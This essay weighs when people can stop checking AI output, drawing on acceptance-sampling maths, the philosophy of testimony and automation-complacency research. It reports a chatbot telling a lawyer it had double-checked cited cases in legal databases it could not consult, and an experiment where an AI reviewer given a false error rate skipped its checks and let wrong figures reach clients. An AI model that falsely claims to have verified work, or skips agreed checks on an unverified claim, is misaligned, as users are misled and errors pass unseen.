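# When can people stop checking the output of AI systems?

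## What it means to stop checking, and when a check is worth its cost

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft contract summaries, medical notes, computer code and financial briefs. Some drafts contain errors, which can be hard to spot because the surrounding text reads well. The person who receives a draft can check it against the source or use it unchecked. Checking takes time, sometimes much of the time the draft saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it. An office that reviews every GPT-5 draft therefore cannot work more than about 3.6 times as fast as its experts did alone, even if every draft is perfect.

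People had to decide how much to check long before AI. Factories face this choice whenever a delivery of parts arrives, and the American military faced it with bullets in the Second World War. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, points out that testing every bullet would leave none to fire, while testing none could let faulty ones reach the battlefield. Quality engineers worked out rules for such cases decades ago. The rules carry over to AI output fairly well, although the numbers needed to apply them are harder to get.

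### Four ways to treat an output

Suppose an office receives 1,000 contract summaries a month from an AI system. Paying a paralegal to check a summary against its contract costs $10. Some summaries contain errors that matter, such as a wrong notice period or an omitted cap on liability. The office loses $500 on average for each faulty summary that nobody catches. A paralegal who checks a faulty summary spots the error four times in five.

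The office can have a person check every summary before anyone relies on it (full review). It can have the paralegal check a random sample, perhaps 100 of the 1,000, and accept the other 900 unread (spot-checking). It can check only flagged cases, which are summaries that the AI has marked as uncertain or that meet one of the office's own rules, such as covering a contract worth over $1 million. Or it can check nothing.

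Spot-checking and checking flagged cases may take the same amount of time, but they serve different purposes. A random sample is representative of all the summaries, but it catches errors only in proportion to its size, so checking 100 of 1,000 summaries finds about a tenth of the errors. If the flags are good, errors are concentrated in the flagged summaries, so the paralegal finds far more of them per hour by checking those, but the results don't show how accurate the unflagged summaries are.

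When the office accepts summaries that nobody has compared with the contract, it follows a policy of default trust. It accepts an output unless there is a reason to doubt it, such as a flag, a client's complaint, or the name of a party that nobody recognises. An office can adopt this policy even if it is sure that the AI makes mistakes. If 1% of summaries are wrong, it should expect ten wrong ones a month, and it can budget for the $5,000 they will cost because catching them would cost more. Buyers of manufactured goods have long knowingly accepted some defects in the same way. In one of its sampling standards, the standards body ASTM treats the buyer's willingness to accept some faulty articles as basic to any plan for inspecting only a sample.

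### The break-even error rate

In the simplest case, whether a check is worth its cost depends on four quantities. The error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong in a way that matters. The detection rate, d, is the share of those errors that a check catches. A check costs c, and an undetected error costs L.

The office pays c for every check, whether or not the summary turns out to be wrong. It gets something back only if the summary is wrong, which has probability p, and the paralegal catches the error, which has probability d. It then saves L. The expected saving is the product of the three, so a check pays when

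p × d × L > c,

or, dividing through, when p is greater than c/(dL). This quantity is the break-even error rate. For the office it comes to 10/(0.8 × 500), or 2.5%.

If an AI gets 1% of summaries wrong, full review costs $11,000 a month: $10,000 for the paralegal's time and $1,000 for the two of the ten errors that the paralegal misses. This assumes that caught errors cost nothing to fix. With no review, the ten errors cost $5,000, so full review costs the office $6,000 a month more. The monthly costs at other error rates are as follows.

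| Error rate | Full review | Spot-check of 10% | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $11,000 | $5,600 | $5,000 |
| 2.5% | $12,500 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| 5% | $15,000 | $24,000 | $25,000 |

Spot-checking is never the cheapest option. Each further check adds the same cost and the same expected saving, so either every check pays or none does. Quality engineers call this the all-or-none rule. The statistician W. Edwards Deming set it out in the 1980s in *Out of the Crisis*. He assumed inspectors who miss nothing, so the break-even error rate is c/L, the cost of a check divided by the loss from an uncaught error.

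Two of Deming's cases, both in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), lead to opposite conclusions. A television maker tested every incoming circuit at 30 cents each. A faulty circuit cost $30 to fix, so testing would break even if 1% of circuits were faulty. Only 15 in 100,000 were, so the firm was wasting nearly $18 on each set of 60 circuits. A department store had mistakes in one transaction in 1,000. A check cost 25 cents and a mistake cost $500 to correct downstream, so the break-even rate was 0.05%, and the store did best by checking every transaction. Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether to check, since every transaction was worth checking even though the clerks were right 99.9% of the time, but so far no check is worthwhile for the office's AI, which is right 99% of the time.

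A flag can lower the total cost by splitting the summaries into groups with different error rates, so that the office can apply the rule to each group. Suppose the AI flags 100 summaries, and these contain six of the ten errors. The flagged group has an error rate of 6%, well above break-even, while the remaining 900 have an error rate of 0.44%, well below it. Checking only the flagged group costs $1,000, and the errors that remain cost $2,600. The total of $3,600 is lower than that of any policy in the first row of the table. But if the flag is no better than chance, the 100 summaries contain one error and the office is back to paying $5,600.

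In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much review such flags save on the kind of document work that financial firms do. Ahuja ran six workflows on four AI models and calculated the share of output a person would have to inspect, starting with the least confident items, to keep the remaining errors at or below 1%. When the AI stated no confidence, the person had to inspect all of the output. When it had to cite its sources and state a confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the error limit held on unseen cases in 17 of 20 set-ups. The office may not get the same saving, because on summaries of real company filings, a correct item had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

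### Where the four numbers come from

An error rate depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) studied three AI scribes, which are products that listen to medical consultations and write the notes. The share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. In the break-even rule, the error rate p and the average loss per error L must use the same definition of error. If the office starts counting misspelt street names, p goes up and L goes down, so anyone who combines the new p with the old L of $500 will order far too much checking.

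The detection rate depends on how much of the output the checker covers. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a reviewer who can verify only a fixed number of the claims in an AI-written document. A successful check shows less about the whole document as the document gets longer. A paralegal with time for five clauses catches most errors in a two-page contract and few in a sixty-page one, so using a single d of 0.8 for the whole pile is a simplification. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If d drops to 0.4, each check is worth less because it catches fewer errors, and the break-even rate doubles to 5%.

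The rule only compares checking with not checking, so it does not justify trusting bad AI when the checkers are bad too. The office can also write the summaries itself. At an error rate of 30%, full review is clearly better than none but still costs $40,000 a month, or $40 a summary. If a paralegal can write a sound summary for $35, the office should drop the AI.

A person can also choose how long to check. Lijo models a check as a search in which the chance that an error remains unfound falls exponentially with time, and asks when to stop. Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. The average saving is the chance that the draft still has an unfound error, multiplied by the chance of finding it in that minute and by the time that finding it would save. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600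 minutes to undo if it gets through. Finding the error therefore saves 600 − 10 = 590 minutes, and the search should stop when the chance of an unfound error has fallen to 5/590, about 0.85%.

That stopping point does not depend on how good the AI is. If the AI's error rate improves from 10% to 2%, a person who follows the rule cuts the check from about twelve minutes to about four and lets the same 0.85% through. Better AI then makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the AI's error rate drops below 0.85% and checking stops altogether. The exact result depends on the exponential curve, and Lijo finds that the share of missed errors shifts under other curves. Still, it is a useful warning to anyone who expects a more accurate model to mean fewer errors in finished work.

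The cost of a check depends more on the task than on the model. Ahuja notes that copying defined fields out of a document is so quick to verify that an AI tool can be worth using even if people review all of its output, whereas checking a decision that requires a lot of judgement may cost nearly as much as making it from scratch. The calculation should also include the cost of fixing the errors that checks catch. If each fix costs the office $50, each catch saves $450 instead of $500, and the break-even rate rises from 2.5% to about 2.8%.

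### Rare disasters and other people's losses

The loss from a missed error is usually the least reliable of the four numbers. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, calls Deming's formula logically unimpeachable but says that damage to a firm's reputation dominates the cost of a missed defect and is hard to quantify.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose that one summary in 10,000 contains an error that costs $1 million, such as a missed renewal date on a lease that a client's business depends on. The office would meet such an error about once in ten months, so six months of records would more likely than not contain none. Yet the risk adds $100 of expected loss to every summary. If the paralegal catches these errors at the usual rate, a $10 check now prevents $84 of expected loss, up from $4. The expected monthly cost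 is $105,000 with no review and $31,000 with full review, so full review is now cheaper, which reverses the earlier result. Review would still be worth paying for if the paralegal caught only 7% of the million-dollar errors.

The argument is easy to abuse. Anyone can imagine a million-dollar error and give it odds of one in 10,000, and the office can't use its records to prove them wrong. An office that counts every such imagined error will never stop checking anything. It can often do better by identifying the contracts where such an error could happen. If only 50 of the month's contracts are large enough for a million-dollar mistake, the office can check those 50 for $500 and accept the rest. Its expected cost then falls to about $25,300, which is less than under full review.

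Expected loss is a questionable yardstick when a loss is irreversible, because it offsets a bad month against many good ones and so assumes that the firm survives the bad month. A small firm that a $1 million claim would close has reason to pay more than the expected loss of $100 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of such a claim. When an error could injure someone or send them to prison, many people would refuse to weigh that harm against the cost of paralegal hours at all. In some fields, the law may require a check regardless of the calculation.

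An office that counts only its own losses in L will skip checks that are worth making. The $500 is what the office loses. If a missed error also costs the client $1,500, the full loss is $2,000 and the break-even rate falls to about 0.6%, so an AI with a 1% error rate needs full review after all.

Workers and employers can also differ over how much checking is worthwhile. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result, while the employer bears a different loss from failure. The worker is fully rational and has no false beliefs about the AI. Even so, workers who are poor at verification can delegate too much and check too little from the employer's point of view, and giving them AI then makes their work less valuable to the employer. Behaviour in the model also changes in jumps,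 so a tiny difference in the ability to verify can separate workers who check carefully from those who don't check at all.

Suppose an error causes the paralegal trouble equivalent to $50, and a check takes them $10 of effort. Their private break-even error rate is 25%, so at an actual rate of 5% they will skip checks that would each have saved the office $20. Telling them to be more careful doesn't address the problem, because skipping those checks is the right choice given their own costs.

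### What a check reveals about other outputs

A check can catch errors in the summary being checked, and the office also learns something from it about the summaries nobody has read and about next month's. The all-or-none rule counts only the first benefit. It holds when outputs are independent and the error rate is known and steady, but AI output often meets neither condition. A system that misreads one lease on a new template will probably misread the next one on that template, and a vendor can replace the model overnight, which may change the error rate.

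At an error rate of 1%, spot-checking 100 summaries takes $1,000 of paralegal time and prevents $400 of losses, so it costs the office $600 more than no review. If an update to the AI raised the error rate to 20%, the office would lose $100,000 a month without review, while full review would cost it $30,000. The paralegal, who normally finds about one error in 100 summaries, would find about 16. If that moved the office to full review one month earlier than client complaints would have, the spot-check would save $70,000. Spot-checking is therefore worth $600 a month if the chance of such a breakdown is at least about 0.9% in any given month, or roughly once in ten years. That threshold seems low for software that changes as often as AI does.

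Deming's rule included this condition from the start. According to SPC for Excel, a firm that has moved to "no inspection" must still inspect often enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Papadakis, a quality engineer who compared the rule with several manufacturing cases, also treats continuous monitoring as a critical assumption. The cases supported the rule, but in several of them the process never became good enough for full inspection to stop.

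Checking a sample gives little protection but can reveal a lot, and this is clearest when errors are very rare. Michel Baudin's blog gives the example of a car-parts supplier with three faulty parts in its last million. The next delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of containing no fault. Inspecting 260 of them raises the chance to 99.7%, which hardly justifies the effort. But finding one faulty part in the delivery is strong evidence that something has changed at the supplier, and a good reason to inspect every part until someone finds out what changed.

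Information is worth paying for only if it could change what someone does. If the office would go on accepting summaries whatever the paralegal found in the sample, the spot-check adds nothing to the $4 of expected saving per summary. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether AI models act on this principle. They put seven models into simulated joint projects with unreliable partners and stated the odds and costs, so that they could compute the best choice exactly. In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before deciding what to replace. The test was worth its price in 42 of those.

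Six of the seven models repeatedly bought tests that cost more than they were worth. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 wasted tests across all the models, 61 could not have improved a later decision whatever the result. Another test cost 0.30 but lowered the expected later loss by only 0.046. The models skipped worthwhile tests less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so most, in 8 of 42 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three stages in 97% of the 324 scenarios, which shows that a model can solve the problem when it is given the odds. People deciding whether to check an AI's work rarely know those odds.

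### How people choose what to verify

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports on an online survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025. Among the 187 who used such tools, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they verify it selectively, and 11% said they never do. A quarter said they weigh the consequences of an error. One participant checked more when a wrong answer would do more damage, when they knew too little to judge the answer, and when it seemed illogical. This is close to the break-even rule, with a guess used for p.

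Others checked an answer only when it looked strange. They were in effect checking flagged cases, with their own intuition as the flag, so they could catch only errors that were noticeable. The 38% figure is probably too high, because some participants who reported verifying everything admitted elsewhere in the survey that they relied uncritically on AI summaries, the same kind of output the office in the example would be checking.

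Larger workplace surveys suggest less checking. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. The *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a survey of over 1,000 American workers by the résumé company Resume Now, found that 35% rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. The survey questions differ too much for these figures to show a trend, and all the figures are self-reported.

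*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents (AI systems that write and change code on their own) submit for approval before starting work. The practitioners put more effort into planning for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. Five of them had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the result or expected to inspect the code later. Both reasons are sound in principle, since a reversible error does less harm and a later check may still catch a mistake. In practice, skipping a check sometimes only postponed the work. One practitioner estimated that reading a skipped section would have saved half an hour during deployment. Another had fallen into the habit of pressing Enter at each request for confirmation.

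These people decided whether to check based on the stakes and their intuition. Lijo instead gave exact numbers to an AI model that was checking financial briefs against company filings. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures in a brief was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it behaved much as Deming would have advised. At 2% it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and at 10% and above it always checked everything. It rarely checked only some of the figures.

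Lijo then gave the model drafts with a 30% error rate and told it the rate was 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the 3% was unverified but still checked nothing.

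## Whether trust without checking can be justified

In the last of Lijo's tests, the AI model skipped its checks because its instructions gave a false error rate. An office can make the same mistake by trusting a vendor's accuracy figure. The break-even rule requires a credible error rate, and even then it only determines whether to check. An office could sensibly accept 1,000 unread summaries on cost grounds and still wonder whether it may rely on one of them to tell a client that the notice period is 90 days.

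Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when a person may believe something just because someone said it. They call this learning from testimony, where "testimony" includes a friend's news about a football match as well as a witness's statement in court. Neither side of the debate proposes doing without testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume as saying that no reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life".

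### Reasons to believe and reasons to doubt

Philosophers who follow Hume hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable before believing what the speaker says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls them reductionists, because they reduce belief in what others say to perception, memory and inference. A hearer hears the words, remembers that such speakers have usually been right, and infers that this one is right too. Anti-reductionists, from Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century to C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge in the twentieth, hold that a hearer may accept what a speaker says unless there is a reason for doubt. The office also trusts by default, but it does so because it has worked out that errors cost it less than checks, whereas an anti-reductionist thinks a hearer may believe a speaker without working anything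 out.

Reductionists face a regress if they ask for evidence that people in general tell the truth. Finding out whether Alice is reliable may mean asking Bill, and then someone has to vouch for Bill. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that seeking such general evidence is hopeless, since children acquire language and their picture of the world by simply trusting adults. She defends a more modest claim, that an adult can often find independent evidence that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement. The speaker has to be sincere and also competent, which means that if she sincerely made the statement, it would be true.

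Fricker holds that hearers must stay alert for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, but need not vet everyone as a security service would. They may presume sincerity as long as no such signs appear. They may also presume competence on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, they need to know something about the particular speaker's abilities.

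According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber doubt that staying alert achieves much, citing psychological evidence that people are poor at telling when a statement is false. A reader of AI output has even less to go on, because a summary has no tone of voice and its errors are written as fluently as the rest. Fricker thinks a theory of why a speaker made a statement on a particular occasion is a better guide than the speaker's past accuracy, and should prevail when the two conflict. People have a workable theory of that kind for other people, but most offices can judge a language model only by its record.

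Jennifer Lackey devised a case that suggests anti-reductionism also has a problem. Someone walking home sees aliens drop a notebook that seems to report, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The walker has no reason to doubt the report but no reason to believe it either, so believing it seems irrational. A person who uses a chatbot without knowing anything about how it works or how well it has performed is in much the same position.

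### Burge's argument, premise by premise

Burge's 1993 paper *Content Preservation* contains the most ambitious defence of accepting what others say. In outline, it runs as follows.

1. People may rely on their own understanding, so if words seem to present something as true, a reader may take them that way.
2. Intelligible words that present something as true are a sign of a rational source.
3. A rational source is a sign of truth, because reason serves to reach the truth.
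4. A reader may therefore accept what the words present as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it.

Burge thinks the entitlement to believe what others say is a priori, meaning that people don't need to learn from experience that speakers are reliable, although experience can overturn the entitlement in a given case. According to *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, his argument depends on people being entitled by default to rely on their own understanding and on the rationality of their source.

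Relying on one's understanding of a sentence is no harder when a language model wrote it than when a person did. A paralegal understands "the tenant must give 90 days' notice" regardless of what produced it. Some philosophers deny that an AI can assert anything, but Burge can avoid part of that dispute because, as Graham notes, Burge prefers the broader expression "present as true" to "assertion".

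The step from intelligible words to a rational source is much weaker. When only people could write clear prose, it was good evidence of a mind. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes language models as systems whose output often can't be told apart from human judgement but isn't produced by judgement. A defender of Burge could reply that models now solve hard problems, so whatever produces the text should count as rational. That may be right, but it relies on empirical findings about particular systems, and Burge's entitlement was supposed to hold without any such findings.

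The link between reason and truth is disputed even for people, since a rational speaker sometimes has good reason to lie. Batoon's *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door* defends Burge by arguing that lying is never rational. This wouldn't help the office much, because a language model can get a clause wrong without intending to deceive. Whether some models also mislead deliberately is an empirical question.

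Even a reader who accepts all of Burge's premises has to consider reasons for doubt, such as having heard that chatbots invent court cases. The office can answer that doubt by pointing out that its own AI gets only 1% of summaries wrong, but then that record justifies the office's belief, which no longer needs the default entitlement.

### Whether anyone is testifying

If AI output isn't testimony, neither side's theory applies to it directly. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that it isn't, because asserting something is an act that the speaker must be able to answer for. If nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, they argue, nobody can hold it accountable for how good a reason for belief its output provides. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) instead requires that a speaker be able to cooperate with an audience in passing on knowledge.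 This is a condition on speakers, so it leaves open what hearers need.

A language model might still inherit some credibility from the people who wrote its training text. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) accepts this only if the corrections people made to one another's claims survive selection and training. It predicts that the general patterns of a practice will survive better than the details of who said what, which a reader would need to trace a claim.

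*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) starts from the observation that people already treat AI systems as informants and adjust how much they believe them according to the subject, the difficulty of the task and the track record. The paper treats this as assessing testimony, and concludes that users need a principled reason to dismiss all of an AI system's statements about its own inner states. But people also adjust how much they trust a bathroom scale, so this adjustment doesn't show that they regard the source as a speaker.

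Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, applies two conditions from the philosophy of testimony, reference and causation, to what chatbots say about themselves. Their standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from most of their training text but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. The wording therefore shows how developers trained the model and is weak evidence about its inner states. The same reasoning applies to chatbots' claims that they have checked their work. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, recounts how a lawyer asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether the cases it had cited were real. It replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. Since no check had caused this reply, it was not evidence that the cases were real. Such an assurance is useful only if the law office can see a record of the lookup.

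### Relying on a machine and trusting it

"Default trust" may be the wrong name for what the office does. Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in 1986, and Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates the difference with a colleague who walks past the door every day at five minutes to noon. Someone who uses this as a signal to go and teach is relying on the colleague, and can only be disappointed if the colleague doesn't appear. If the colleague had promised to knock, not knocking would be a betrayal. Baier explained trust by the goodwill that people ascribe to one another, while Katherine Hawley argued that to trust people is to believe they have committed to do something and rely on them to do it. On either account, an office can rely on its AI but can trust only the people who sell it, and on Hawley's account it can trust them only to do what they have committed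 to do.

Nguyen argues that people can also have another kind of trust, one that extends to objects. An experienced climber doesn't think about whether the rope will hold, which leaves all of their attention for the climb. Trusting something in this sense means being disposed to accept that it will do its job and to turn aside questions about whether it will. People need to trust some things in this way because their attention is limited.

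Critics can say that being betrayed by a rope is only a metaphor. Nguyen answers that even a metaphor would need explaining. After an earthquake, people rely on the ground as much as before, but they no longer feel the same way about it. Sanford Goldberg suggests that such feelings are about the manufacturer. That explanation fits a new phone, but a climber with an old rope wants to know what has happened to it since it left the factory, and the maker's intentions are irrelevant to that.

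On Nguyen's view, a person can investigate first and adopt an unquestioning attitude afterwards. Magnus is therefore too quick to object that belief in a chatbot's output should come from reflection, which such an attitude excludes. Nguyen also gives the example of a researcher who studies how memory fails but still acts on her own memory of the time of her doctor's appointment. Similarly, paralegals in an office could use each AI summary without questioning it, while a colleague checks a random sample to see whether the system still works.

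The drawback of an unquestioning attitude is that reopening a question takes stronger evidence than answering it badly would have taken in the first place. A paralegal with this attitude will therefore pass over small oddities that are easy to investigate. Nguyen also warns that software can change without the user's knowledge, whereas a climber can inspect a rope for signs of age. He calls people technologically gullible when they build new tools into their thinking without considering this danger.

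### Judging someone who knows more

Unlike the paralegal, who can at least read a contract, a client who asks an AI system about tax law may have no way to judge the answer. The same difficulty arises with human experts. In 2001, Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree, what qualified people say about the experts' competence, signs of interest or bias, and past success.

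Each of these is harder to use with AI. A novice who can't judge an argument directly may go by how well an expert handles objections, but chatbots handle objections fluently whether or not they are right. Goldman also pointed out that when a guru's followers agree with him, their agreement adds nothing if they simply repeat what he says. Two AI models trained on similar data may likewise share a mistake. Past success remains the most promising, because a novice can often verify afterwards what they couldn't have predicted. Goldman's example was an eclipse, which anyone can see on the day. In the office's case, staff eventually learn from the landlord's reply whether the client gave notice in time.

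Linda Zagzebski holds that when a novice has found a real authority, the authority's belief should replace the novice's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them, a view known as pre-emption. She argues that a novice who keeps weighing will sometimes overrule the authority, usually wrongly. Arnon Keren applies a similar idea to precautions. On his account, trusting a speaker means seeing their trustworthiness as a reason not to guard against their being wrong. Lackey has pressed the main objection, that a novice who has set aside all their own reasons has no way left to recognise an outrageous answer. She would treat experts as advisers, whose word is strong evidence to be weighed with everything else.

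Each side is partly right. Suppose all ten errors in the month's 1,000 summaries concern notice periods, and a paralegal who knows the clients can guess the notice period without opening the contract. The guess is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. In 99 cases the AI is right and the guess is wrong, in nine the guess is right and the AI is wrong, and in one both are wrong. Always preferring the guess would turn ten errors into 100, so Zagzebski is right that the paralegal shouldn't overrule the AI. But in the 108 cases where only one of them is right, the AI's error rate is about 8%, more than three times the break-even rate. Opening those contracts costs $1,080 and, at the usual detection rate, prevents $3,600 of losses, so a conflicting guess is still a good reason to check a summary.

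### Reliable processes that nobody can follow

Some philosophers think a belief can be justified by the process that produced it, even if the believer can't explain that process. Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea, which comes from Goldman, to computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to check. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true results. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes the next cup more likely to be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

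Goldman's original theory doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want researchers to be able to give reasons for thinking it is, and they name four sources for those reasons. The first is verification, which tests whether a program correctly carries out the model behind it, together with validation, which tests whether its results match the world. The second is robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models share. The third is the history of successes and failures, and the fourth, a weaker source, is expert knowledge. A language model doesn't work from a set of equations for a correct contract summary, so the office can do little verification in this sense, but it can validate summaries by comparing them with the contracts.

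In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and warns against judging a system by its accuracy alone. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built a system that sorted over 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it on random labels, accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggested that it had not merely memorised the photos. Durán argues that such a result still cannot justify believing that a person is a criminal, because no sound science connects faces with crime. An office could be misled in a similar way if it tested its AI against old summaries that contained the same misreading.

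Paul Humphreys raised a different objection, that one terrible error can destroy confidence in a system even if it barely changes the error rate. His worry resembles the office's one-in-10,000 mistake that costs $1 million. Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that such errors happen when a test or safeguard was missing, inadequate or incorrect. The Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds after launch because a number in its guidance system was too large for the space available to store it. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly verifying it for the new rocket's flight path. The reply is convincing for Ariane, since formal verification would have exposed the fault, but it is less helpful to an office that doesn't know which test it has left out.

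*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) argues that reliability depends on the user as well as the machine. When a robot's display reads "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable ones in another. Schmidt and Blatt add that Durán and Formanek never say how often a process must be right to count as reliable, and that the answer depends on what is at stake. The break-even rule gives one practical answer, which is that the process must be right 97.5% of the time if the office counts only its own losses, and over 99% if it counts the client's too. Most users can't assess any of this, so Schmidt and Blatt think they will have to depend on independent certifiers.

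### A thermometer, an encyclopedia, a stranger and a chatbot

People can trust a thermometer without asking whether it is sincere. Its maker compared it with a known standard over a stated range, and it works the same way from day to day. Reductionists and anti-reductionists can both treat it as an instrument, and trust in it fits the reliabilist account of justification well.

An encyclopedia is testimony, but its readers can't watch the authors for signs of deceit. They judge it by the publisher's reputation and the writing style, since a person who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics. Many people have also read the same article, and some of them will have reported its mistakes.

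The anti-reductionists' best example is a stranger giving directions. A traveller who has just arrived in a country asks someone in the street where their hotel is and is told it is three blocks away. The traveller seems justified in believing this, despite knowing almost nothing about the speaker. A reductionist can reply that the traveller knows that people in general tend to know their own neighbourhood and rarely gain by misleading a tourist. The traveller can also easily test the answer by walking there.

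A general chatbot offers few of these assurances. It can write like a physicist even when it is wrong, and it composes each answer afresh, so no earlier reader has corrected that answer. There is also no particular area it can be presumed to know. Magnus argues that a single reliability figure for chatbots makes no sense, because accuracy varies with the product, the date, the topic and the wording of the question. This is a strong objection to trusting a chatbot about everything, but a weaker one to trusting the office's AI, which does one task on one kind of document, so the office can measure its error rate and measure it again after an update.

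Magnus also argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it models only discourse, not the world. This argument is less persuasive. Magnus accepts that a language model trained only on Othello games formed an internal representation of the board, and a system that can open a legal database isn't limited to what people tend to write about cases.

What evidence the office should collect depends on which of these views it accepts. A reductionist would want checked summaries from the same version of the AI on the same kinds of contract, with the number decided statistically. An anti-reductionist would ask for less but, because of the problem with Burge's second premise, would still need some evidence that the system reasons well about contracts. Anyone who wants the AI's word to replace the paralegal's judgement has to show that the AI does better than the paralegal on the same documents,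 since a high score alone doesn't show which of them should defer to the other. A computational reliabilist would add tests for rare, serious errors and an explanation of why those tests are sound. Before anyone stopped questioning individual summaries, the office would also need a guarantee that it will be told of every update, because Nguyen warns of hidden changes.

No amount of such evidence would satisfy Sparrow et al., because accuracy doesn't make a machine answerable for what it produces. The office would need someone answerable for the summaries, either a lawyer who signs them or a vendor that must pay for errors under its contract.

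## Why people miss errors in output that is usually right

A lawyer who signs the office's summaries protects its clients only if someone finds the errors before the summaries go out. The calculations so far are based on a paralegal spotting four faulty summaries in five. That may be realistic when errors are common, but people tend to catch a smaller share of a machine's mistakes when it is almost always right.

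Psychologists use two overlapping terms for the problem. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right. Automation bias is the habit of using a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to errors of commission and omission. A paralegal makes an error of commission when they tell a client that the notice period is 90 days because the AI's summary gives that figure, although the contract on their desk gives 60. They make an error of omission when they skip an odd clause because the AI hasn't flagged it.

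People can miss an AI system's errors even if they don't think highly of it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. For example, a paralegal who thinks poorly of the AI may still approve its summaries without checking them when hurrying to finish work on a Friday.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

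In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps as the session went on, a decline now known as the vigilance decrement. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) concluded from such studies that nobody can do the job of watching for rare faults in an automated factory or power plant, because even a highly motivated person can watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm has to detect the faults instead, and then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers traditionally kept operators attentive by making them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in, just as they can mark a contract summary "reviewed" without taking it in.

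Bainbridge also pointed out that a firm installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the two disagree, it is unclear why anyone should side with the operator. This objection is strong for a client reading an AI's advice on tax law, but weaker in the contract office, where a paralegal can settle most disagreements by opening the contract.

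People also miss frequent failures when they have other tasks to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which 40 people ran a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the gauges and corrected the malfunctions it detected, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The program's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were catching far fewer of the program's failures than those in the other group.

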